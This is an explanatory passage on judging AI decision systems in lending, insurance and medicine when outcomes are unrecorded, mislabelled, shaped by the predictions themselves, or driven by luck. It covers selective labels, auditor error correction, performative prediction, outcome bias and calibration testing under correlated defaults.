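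Unrecorded information can cause worse problems than making a model less accurate. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the syndrome only with cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test that they give to few patients.

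The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within 10 days. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then used the models to rank patients who had had neither catheterisation nor a stress test by their risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models tended to rank lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones.

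Doctors usually catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else alarms them, such as severe symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG may therefore accompany serious disease. A model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal result as a sign of disease, even though it is usually reassuring in untested patients.

Major cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. But the researchers also trained models on separate forms of the disease, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, and evaluated them on the same untested patients. The model for blocked arteries, which often leave visible traces on an ECG, scored 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of untested patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event,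 compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. The choice of outcome can't explain this reversal, because the blocked-artery model ranked the same patients well on the same outcome.

Schubert and colleagues used a simulation to test whether weighting could improve a model's score among untested patients. The model scored 0.378 both without weights and with weights based on the ECG alone. Weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested, which included information hidden from the model, raised the score to 0.638. A real hospital or lender would not know those chances.

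A similar reversal could occur in lending. Suppose underwriters approve people with poor credit files only when they know something reassuring, such as a wealthy relative's promise to help. Those loans perform well, and an AI trained on them learns that people with poor files are safe to lend to. If the AI then replaces the underwriters, it will approve people with poor files even when there is no such promise. Back-testing on past loans would not reveal this problem, because underwriters would have approved every loan in the test.

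### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people decide similar cases, the more lenient ones approve some cases that the stricter ones would refuse, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this fact to build an evaluation method called contraction, designed to work even when decision-makers rely on unrecorded information.

Suppose that, before adopting its AI, our lender had two groups of underwriters and gave each a random 10,000 applications. The strict group approved 6,000 and the lenient group 8,000. To test the AI, the lender ranks the lenient group's 8,000 loans by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 2,000. It can then compare the AI with the strict underwriters at the same approval rate:

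| Who decides | Approved | Defaults | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict underwriters | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| Lenient underwriters | 8,000 | 640 | 8% |
| Lenient underwriters, then the AI | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |

Every default in the table really happened, so the lender has not had to guess any outcomes. The comparison is valid only if both groups received similar cases, which would not be true if the lender had sent difficult applications to its most experienced staff. The comparison also can't test the AI at approval rates above the lenient group's 80%. The 4% is the result for the AI working after lenient underwriters had already rejected 2,000 applicants, perhaps for reasons the AI could not see.

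*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm's choices with judges' bail decisions, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other strategies. In one policy simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Nobody released or detained a defendant on the algorithm's advice.

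A judge may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict, such as violence or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their results, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. A later study by Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes about defendants, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

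Comparing the two groups of underwriters can also help us learn about borderline applicants. The lenient group made 2,000 more loans and had 340 more defaults. If it would have approved everyone the strict group approved, 17% of those extra borrowers defaulted, so the strict group was right on average to refuse them.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. If Z is the assigned decision-maker, their formula for the default rate among applicants with features X is

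P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

In our example, ignoring features, this is (0.064 − 0.030) / (0.80 − 0.60), which is again 17%. But the formula treats 17% as the rate for all applicants, not just borderline ones. That would be true only if 53% of the 2,000 people the lenient group refused would default. In general, the formula requires that hidden differences between applicants do not link their risk of default to how much their approval depends on which underwriter they get. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions for exact identification overly strong and also derive bounds that don't need this one. In our example, the lenient group's records alone put the overall rate between 6.4% and 26.4%. That range is half as wide as our lender's because the lenient group refused half as many people.

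### How a fixed rule removes the variation

These comparisons become impossible for new applications once a single AI approves everyone with a predicted risk below t, because no applicant could have been assigned a more lenient decision-maker. Weighting also fails, since the chance of approval is 1 below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Chang and Wiens warn that threshold-based decisions lead to weak overlap and leave "holes" in the training data.

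A fixed rule solves the problem of hidden information if the AI uses only recorded features, the lender has kept them all, and no staff override the result. Nothing unrecorded can then influence who gets a loan. But this doesn't help with applicants above the risk threshold, because no one like them was approved. Any estimate of their risk has to be extrapolated from safer applicants.

The lender could use outcomes from when people made the decisions, but these become less relevant as the economy and the applicants change. A change in the threshold helps a little. If t falls from 12% to 10%, older loans show how applicants between the two figures used to perform. To learn about the people it refuses now, the lender has to deliberately introduce some variation into its decisions again.

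### Approving a random few

The lender can do this by approving a small random share of the applicants its AI would refuse. Suppose it approves 2% of the 4,000, or 80 applicants, and 16 of them default. The estimated default rate among refused applicants is then 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 29%.

Each of the 80 loans stands for 50 refused applicants, so the 16 defaults represent 800. Adding the 240 defaults among ordinary approvals gives an estimated default rate of 10.4% for all 10,000 applicants, with a range of about 6.9% to 13.9%. Without the experiment, the range was 2.4% to 42.4%. This is still inverse-probability weighting, but it needs no assumption about why applicants were refused, because the lender set the probability itself.

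An average default rate of 20% suggests that the AI is right to refuse these people as a group, but some of them may be good borrowers, and the sample is too small to show reliably which ones. Suppose that only 2 of the 40 applicants closest to the threshold default. A 5% default rate looks profitable, but the 95% range extends from below 1% to about 17%, well past the 10% break-even point. Repeating the experiment for four quarters would give 320 loans and narrow the uncertainty about the overall 20% to about 4 points, provided that applicants do not change over that time.

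The lender could also vary the odds of approval. It might approve 5% of the 1,000 refused applicants nearest the threshold and 1% of the other 3,000, again making 80 loans. Each loan would represent 20 people in the first group and 100 in the second. This gives a more precise answer near the threshold, where the lender is most likely to change its policy, but a less precise one for the riskiest applicants. Chen and colleagues point to research on online learning that balances the benefits of such exploration against its drawbacks.

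Random loans need the same terms and treatment as any others. If staff know which loans belong to the experiment and give those borrowers more help, the lender will learn little about ordinary lending from the results. The lender should also leave these loans out of the default rate it uses for a gate. Including them would raise the rate from 4% to 4.2% and penalise the AI for loans it had advised against.

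### Who bears the cost

The lender earns 100 dollars on each of the 64 repaid loans and loses 900 on each of the 16 defaults. The experiment therefore costs 8,000 dollars a quarter, about 2% of the 360,000 dollars that the lender earns from its other loans.

Some borrowers end up worse off too. Sixty-four people get a loan they wouldn't otherwise have had and repay it, but 16 are left with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record. The lender can reduce the harm by limiting the size of the loans and excluding anyone a default would ruin, but the results then won't apply to larger loans or to the people excluded. Random releases from jail would be harder to defend, because the victims of any resulting crime would have had no part in the decision.

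Randomly denying a few valid insurance claims to see what happens would be harder to justify than randomly approving a few loans. A lender generally has no duty to lend to a particular applicant, so a random approval offers something extra, but an insurer that denies a valid claim breaks a promise to someone who may be ill and may go without treatment. The insurer would also learn little from the experiment, since many patients with valid claims never appeal.

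Randomly paying denied claims would be kinder but no more informative, because payment does not reveal whether a claim was valid. A lender has to make a loan to learn whether the borrower repays it, but a claim is already valid or invalid when the insurer receives it. The insurer can therefore have independent reviewers examine a random sample of both paid and denied claims. If they check 80 of 4,000 denials and find that 16 were wrong, the estimate is again 20%, or 800 wrongful denials. The insurer can then pay those 16 patients, and it does not have to deny any valid claims to run the experiment.

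## Outcomes that are recorded wrongly or altered by the decision

Even if independent reviewers examined every claim, they would get some wrong. Such errors in recorded outcomes are called label noise. Checking the records again would catch these errors, but not labels that are accurate and still misleading. If an insurer pays a disputed claim to keep a large customer, its records correctly show a reversed denial, though the denial may have been right. If a lender charges so much interest that a borrower can't keep up the payments, the default is real, but the lender helped cause it.

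### How auditors' mistakes change the error rate

Suppose an insurer's AI pays 10,000 claims in a quarter and should have refused 400 of them, or 4%. Auditors catch 90% of the 400 but also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,600 valid claims. They flag 360 + 192 = 552 claims, so the recorded error rate is 5.5%. In general,

recorded rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity is the share of wrong payments that the auditors catch, here 90%. Specificity is the share of correct payments that they leave alone, here 98%.

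Of the 552 flags, 192 (about 35%) are false. The share is this high, even though the auditors are right about 98% of valid claims, because there are 24 valid claims for every invalid one. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives as the true rate × sensitivity, divided by the recorded rate. If the insurer retrained its AI on these labels, it would teach the AI to refuse claims like the 192 valid ones that were wrongly flagged.

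If the auditors become stricter and wrongly flag 3% of valid claims, the recorded rate rises to 6.5%, although the AI has not changed. A gate set at 6% would then withdraw the AI's authority for no good reason. If instead the AI's rationales become more persuasive, and the auditors catch only 70% of wrong payments while still wrongly flagging 2% of valid claims, the recorded rate falls to 4.7% even though the AI's decisions are no better.

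### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0552 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 4%. The correction applies only to the overall rate and can't identify which claims the auditors got wrong.

To use it, the insurer has to know how often its auditors are wrong. A panel of senior experts might examine a random sample of 2,500 paid claims and find that 100 were invalid and 2,400 were valid. The auditors might have flagged 90 of the invalid claims and 48 of the valid ones. The sample must include claims that the auditors passed, because any invalid claims they missed are among those.

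If the panel's figures were exact, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 3.5% to 4.5%. Allowing for chance in the panel's sample widens it to 3.2% to 4.8%. The panel's 2,500 claims would have given about the same range on their own, so the method saves work only if the insurer reuses the panel's figures in later quarters. The auditors may have changed by then. If they now wrongly flag 3% of valid claims and the insurer still assumes 2%, the "corrected" rate is 5.1%.

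Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) write in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the estimator. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The estimator reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

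Without an audited sample, an analyst can try a range of plausible error rates and rule out those that give impossible results. For instance, if the auditors flag only 1.5% of all claims, an assumed false-flag rate of 2% gives a negative true rate.

### When an accurate label measures the wrong thing

Better auditing doesn't help if the recorded outcome is not what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The extra care is for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost.

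The algorithm did well when judged by cost. In data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, the two groups had similar costs at every level of predicted risk. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

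The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. As a result, the more accurately the algorithm predicted cost, the more it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues cite barriers to getting care and patients' relationships with doctors as likely reasons for the difference in cost.

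In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the qualifying score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Counts of diagnosed illnesses may miss some illnesses in people who see doctors less often. But blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

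The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

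An insurer's record of reversed denials can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose patients appeal 1,000 of an AI's denials, and the insurer pays the 300 smallest claims without review because reviewing them would cost more than paying. Reviewers examine the other 700 and overturn 140. The recorded reversal rate is 44%, but the reviewers disagreed with the AI in only 20% of the cases they reviewed. If the insurer raises the limit for automatic payment, the reversal rate will rise even if the AI doesn't change. Recording the reason for each payment would solve this problem, although nobody would know whether the 300 small denials were right.

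### Using experts where they agree

Sometimes no single recorded outcome matches the purpose of the decision. At Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline, the label was whether a child was removed from home, but a child can be in danger even if support allows the family to stay together. De-Arteaga's earlier work on the hotline used agreement among experts to fill in missing labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) also uses such agreement to replace labels that are too narrow.

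As in the earlier work, the researchers pick out cases where a model is at least 95% sure what the call workers would decide. Only one worker handled each call, so apparent agreement might reflect the habits of one person who takes most of the night calls. They therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more, and leave out cases where the prediction depends on just a few workers. They use the workers' decision as the label in the remaining cases and keep the recorded outcome in all others.

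They tested the method on 46,544 calls. A model trained only on removals often gave low priority to families who were later offered services, and to cases where a social worker later confirmed the allegations. Training on the mixed labels improved precision on both kinds of case while keeping performance on removals. This is encouraging because the models were not trained on either outcome. But both outcomes also depend on social workers' judgement and exist only for calls that led to an investigation.

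The researchers also simulated decisions about which emergency patients need priority. The recorded label was hospitalisation, which missed some older patients and patients in severe pain. When the simulated experts recognised these patients, mixed labels raised the AUC from 0.796 to about 0.86. But when every expert turned away all women, mixed labels reduced the AUC from 0.795 to 0.602. When only half the experts did this, the AUC was still 0.816, because the experts' disagreement kept most of the bias out of the labels.

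The experts' decisions alone cannot show whether they share a prejudice, so De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation where every expert turned away women, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the less extreme cases. A large shift is a warning sign, not proof of prejudice, because correcting a biased label like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found would also change who gets selected.

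### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Suppose a lender's AI predicts an 8% default rate for 1,000 applicants, so the lender charges them 18% interest instead of its usual 10%. On a three-year loan of 10,000 dollars, this adds about 39 dollars to each monthly payment. If 80 borrowers default, the prediction appears accurate. But perhaps only 50 would have defaulted at the usual rate, and the higher interest caused the other 30 defaults. The lender could not tell this from its records, because everyone in the group paid the higher rate.

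*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. The paper illustrates this with a bank's interest rates, a simplified example that is not evidence about real banks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will probably die, and the withdrawal causes the death.

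A prediction can also influence how staff later handle a case. If staff refuse a borrower an extension because of a high risk score, the loan may reach 120 days past due even though a similar loan with a lower score would not.

### Warnings that look false because they worked

A useful prediction can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose the AI warns that 500 borrowers each have a 20% risk of default. Staff call them and offer payment plans, and 50 default instead of the expected 100. The AI appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even though its warning was correct and helped staff prevent 50 defaults.

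*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments mainly for patients at high predicted risk, fewer of those patients return, and the model's positive predictive value looks too low.

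Retraining on these outcomes can undo the benefit. The lender's new model would predict a 10% risk for such borrowers. If staff call only borrowers with a predicted risk above 15%, the calls stop, and 100 of the next 500 borrowers default. A model retrained on those defaults predicts 20% again, and the calls resume. Someone who saw only the default rates might think the borrowers kept changing. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows more generally that a change in who gets treatment can change the relationship between people's features and their outcomes.

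### Where retraining leads

Perdomo and colleagues describe these effects mathematically. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when the lender uses a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ measure the model's error on a case Z. The model's average error in use, which they call its performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the distribution is fixed. Here, changing θ also changes the outcomes that the lender uses to judge the model.

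A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes in the model have sufficiently small effects on outcomes. The lender's 15% cut-off breaks the last condition, because a slight change in a prediction near it can double the default rate.

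Their coin-flip example shows what happens when retraining does settle. In lending terms, suppose that 70% of risky borrowers and 30% of safe ones would default if predictions had no effect. Each prediction moves the group's default rate from that baseline further away from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. If the lender predicts 70% for the risky borrowers, the gap is 20 points, so 74% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate converge at 75%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, although its predictions have raised the risky borrowers' default rate by five points.

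In this example, a different model from the stable one has the smallest prediction error. It predicts that 83.3% of risky borrowers will default, but 76.7% do. Although it is badly calibrated, its average squared error is lower because it pushes risky borrowers further towards default and safe ones further towards repayment, which makes both groups' outcomes easier to predict. A lender that judged its AI only by prediction error would prefer this model, even though more of its risky borrowers default.

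### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

To judge the warnings fairly, the lender needs to know how many of the flagged borrowers would have defaulted without a call. It could look only at those staff didn't call. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine when this works in hospitals. One of their examples is a sepsis alert that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner.

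Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so a model's overall error rate among them is a poor guide to its performance on everyone. Comparing patients with the same predicted risk avoids this problem, provided that doctors don't also choose whom to treat using signs that nobody recorded. Even if they do, hospitals can detect changes over time as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose the lender's staff call the borrowers who seem most worried, and the rest default at 16% instead of 20%. The lender can infer from a later rise to 19% that the underlying risk has risen by three points, but only if staff still choose whom to call in the same way.

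They may not, because people's trust in an AI changes as they use it. If staff come to trust it so much that they call nearly everyone it flags, too few flagged borrowers will be left uncalled to reveal a problem quickly. Feng and colleagues tested their method on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm about an unchanging version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

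A more reliable approach is to choose at random who is treated differently because of a prediction. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) compares such hold-out groups to the control groups in clinical trials. Suppose an AI predicts that 8% of 2,000 applicants will default. Because of the prediction, the lender charges a random half of them 18% interest, and it charges the other half its usual 10%. If 80 borrowers default at the higher rate and 50 at the usual rate, the higher rate added an estimated three percentage points to the default rate, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 5.2.

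That experiment costs the lender some interest but helps the borrowers who pay less. Testing the calls is harder to justify, because the lender would have to withhold help. If a call halves a 20% risk of default, not calling 100 such borrowers causes about 10 extra defaults. But if staff don't have time to call everyone, the lender can choose whom to call by lottery and compare the two groups without making fewer calls.

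## Telling bad decisions from bad luck

A lender could have an accurate record of every outcome and still misjudge its AI, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Our lender breaks even at a 10% risk of default, so lending to someone with a 4% risk is a good decision, even though about four in every 100 such borrowers will default. Lending to someone with a 30% risk is a bad decision, but seven times out of ten the borrower repays and the decision looks fine.

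### How results colour judgement

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the odds were the same. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings were also higher when the outcome was good.

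Students might suspect that a physician knew more than the description revealed, so another experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed 200 dollars for an 80% chance of 300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the 200 dollars instead, they rated him higher if the gamble would have lost.

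Twenty students is a small sample, and because each saw both versions of the operation, many remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues showed each of 692 people online only one version. Ratings after a success were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than after a failure. Even among people who said outcomes should not matter, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

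Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, if the evaluator has no better source. In a series of similar decisions, such as a cohort of loans, outcomes also help an evaluator estimate the probabilities, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps someone estimate the share of red ones. But a manager reviewing a single default is in the same position as the students, and would judge the decision to lend more fairly without knowing how the loan ended.

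### Testing the choice itself

Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, makes the same objection about claims triage, where an insurer's AI decides which claims need a specialist. Labels based on outcomes may count a decision as wrong because a claim that looked routine deteriorated for reasons nobody could have foreseen, or as right because a mishandled claim settled cheaply. Such labels partly reflect luck. Helzner proposes a separate test of whether the AI combines probabilities and stakes consistently.

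Helzner uses the standard of subjective expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best average result, given one's own probabilities and values. Suppose a specialist review costs $500 and saves $50,000 if the claim is severe. The review is worthwhile when the chance of a severe claim is above 1%, so a consistent AI would order it at 2% but not at 0.5%. If the possible saving rose to $200,000, it should order the review at 0.5% too. An insurer can test for this consistency on invented claims, without waiting for outcomes.

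In *AI Decision Evaluation*, Helzner (2026) argues for measuring how much each departure from the standard matters. An AI that wavers between two nearly equal options does little harm, but one that ignores small chances of very large losses could be expensive, even if it matches most past labels, since most claims are routine.

One way to measure consistency is to assume that an AI chooses option k with a probability proportional to exp(α × U(k)), where U(k) is the option's expected utility. If α is 0, the choices are random, and the higher α is, the more reliably the AI picks the best option. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-4o chose which insurance claims to forward for investigation. It made 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. As the temperature rose, α fell overall,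 with a 99% probability that the trend was real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend on the same task. The pilot was mainly a test of the measure, and both models date from 2024.

The pilot uses the same choices to estimate α and the AI's beliefs and values. A high α therefore means that the choices fit some set of probabilities and values, which may be the wrong ones.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, examine a related property called coherence. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two adjacent ranges of a stock's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. Anyone who could bet at those odds would profit whatever the stock did. Among the 15 models they tested, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91,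 though some may have learned the outcomes in training. But a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Helzner likewise presents the consistency test as a supplement to outcome analysis.

### Whether luck averages out

The usual reply to the objection is that luck averages out over many decisions. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults among 6,000 loans with a 4% risk has a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 15, so about 95% of such groups will have between 210 and 270 defaults. One default is almost no evidence against the AI, but 300 in a group would be strong evidence that it had underestimated the risk.

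A lender should work out in advance how many loans it needs. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the default rate is still 4%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has risen to 5%. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. With p₀ = 0.04 and p₁ = 0.05, the number of matured loans it needs is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

or about 2,560. The lender would raise the alarm at 119 defaults, compared with the 102 it expects. (The value-at-risk test that bank regulators use for trading losses also sets a limit on a count of bad results.)

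Smaller changes take far more data to detect. A rise from 4% to 4.5% takes about 9,900 loans, or more than a cohort and a half. Our lender can collect that many, but a bank whose AI makes 50 large business loans a year would need about 51 years to detect even the rise to 5%.

### When many loans go bad together

Borrowers do not default independently. A recession can cost thousands of them their jobs in the same quarter, and a storm can send an insurer thousands of claims in a day. If any two loans in a cohort have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of defaults is

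n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Even a correlation of 0.001 multiplies the variance for 6,000 loans by seven and widens the 95% range from 210–270 to about 161–319. The lender would see this correlation if economic conditions moved the underlying default rate up or down by about 0.6 percentage points in a typical quarter.

A lender that ignored this correlation would often blame its AI for the effects of the economy. A test that assumes independent loans raises an alarm at 265 defaults, which would produce false alarms in 5% of cohorts if the loans were independent but does so in about 27% when they are correlated. Tasche (2003) concludes in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* that the standard test does not appear appropriate for loan portfolios, and derives thresholds that allow for dependence. In our example, the threshold would rise to about 306. That corrects the false alarm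 rate, but the lender's chance of noticing a rise in the default rate to 5% drops from 98% to about 45%.

More loans hardly help. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent loans that would give equally precise results, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size for 6,000 loans with a correlation (ρ) of 0.001 is 857. It can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1,000, however large the cohort, which is well short of the 2,560 the lender needs. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a working paper from the international body of bank supervisors, concluded that no really powerful tests of calibration were available and that correlation might make them impossible to develop.

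Data from more periods helps because economic conditions change. If conditions in each quarter were independent of those in the next, three cohorts would together provide as much information as about 2,570 independent loans. But a recession can last for several quarters, so three bad cohorts in a row may reflect one piece of bad luck. Weather forecasters have well-established validation methods, as *Validation of Default Probabilities* notes, but they also have new weather to test their forecasts against every day. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, proposes a correction for correlation both between borrowers and over time. It applies the correction to data that the authority collected between 2017 and 2024, and looks for models whose errors persist.

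Correlated luck also makes it risky to choose among several AIs by one year's results. An AI that lent heavily to a single booming industry could easily come first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that contests can reward this kind of bet, because a forecaster's whole score may depend on a few correct guesses. It is unclear whether current language models make such bets. The paper recommends testing over several separate periods.

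### Comparing decisions made in the same period

The lender can't remove a recession's effects from its results, but it can find out how another method would have done in the same recession. Suppose it randomly assigns half of a quarter's applications to the AI and half to its underwriters, and has each approve 60% of its share. Random assignment gives them similar applicants, and the fixed approval rate prevents either from looking better by refusing more people.

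In a bad quarter, 165 of the AI's 3,000 borrowers might default (5.5%), along with 210 of the underwriters' 3,000 (7%). The AI's default rate is well above the 4% it predicted, but it is 1.5 percentage points below the underwriters' rate, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 2.7 points. The AI's predictions were too optimistic for a recession, but it chose borrowers better than the underwriters did. If the underwriters' default rate was 4% the year before, comparing the AI with those earlier results would have suggested that it chose worse.

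The comparison needs more loans, because chance now affects two default rates instead of one. To detect a difference between 4% and 5% with the same error rates as before, the lender needs about 5,300 loans in each group, or nearly two quarters' worth. The comparison also doesn't remove every kind of luck. If the AI happened to favour restaurant workers and restaurants then closed, its results would look worse, so results from several periods are still valuable.

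The lender faces a different problem if it wants to test the AI as an adviser to its underwriters. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who rely more on an algorithm when they see its recommendations in a larger share of their cases. If underwriters behave this way, an experiment that gives them advice on half of their applications will not show what they would do with advice on all of them.

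### What the individual predictions add

A default rate uses only the total, so errors in different risk groups can cancel out. This happened in the earlier example, where 120 of 3,000 borrowers defaulted in each of the 2% and 6% risk groups. A calibration test compares expected and actual defaults within each group. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, for example, squares each group's error, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. Here the sum is about 82. If loans were independent, chance alone would produce a sum above 6 only once in 20 times.

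The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. In each row of this table, 240 of the 6,000 borrowers default:

| Predicted risk in each half | Defaults in each half | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% and 6% | 60 and 180 | 0.0380 |
| 4% and 4% | 60 and 180 | 0.0384 |
| 2% and 6% | 120 and 120 | 0.0388 |

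The predictions in the second row get the total right but fail to separate safe borrowers from risky ones. Those in the third row assign different risks to borrowers who were equally risky. The Brier score penalises both faults, but the default rate doesn't reflect either because it is 4% in every row.

The first two rows are predictions about the same loans, so much of the luck cancels out when we compare them. With 6,000 independent loans, even the small gap of 0.0004 is about four times its standard error. Scores from different periods are much harder to compare. For example, if every borrower had an 8% risk and the AI predicted exactly that, its score would be 0.0736, nearly twice as bad as any in the table.

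Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasters can be hard to rank with limited data. They collected forecasts from 15 models for 100 combinations of stock and date, and calculated margins of error by date because stocks can move together on the same day. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different scores.

### Looking at the results more than once

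If nothing changes and the cohorts are independent, a lender that tests each quarterly cohort with a 5% risk of a false alarm has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and 46% in three years. Retesting the same growing pool of loans every week also adds false alarms. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) points out that classical p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if nothing had changed, are often invalid when the results determine when testing stops.

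Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. One kind uses e-values, which work like winnings from a fair bet. Suppose the lender starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the default rate is 4%. It multiplies its money by 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 for every default and by 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99, for every repaid loan. If the rate is 4%, the bet breaks even on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The lender can therefore check after every loan and raise the alarm at 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is 5%, the alarm comes after roughly 2,500 loans on average.

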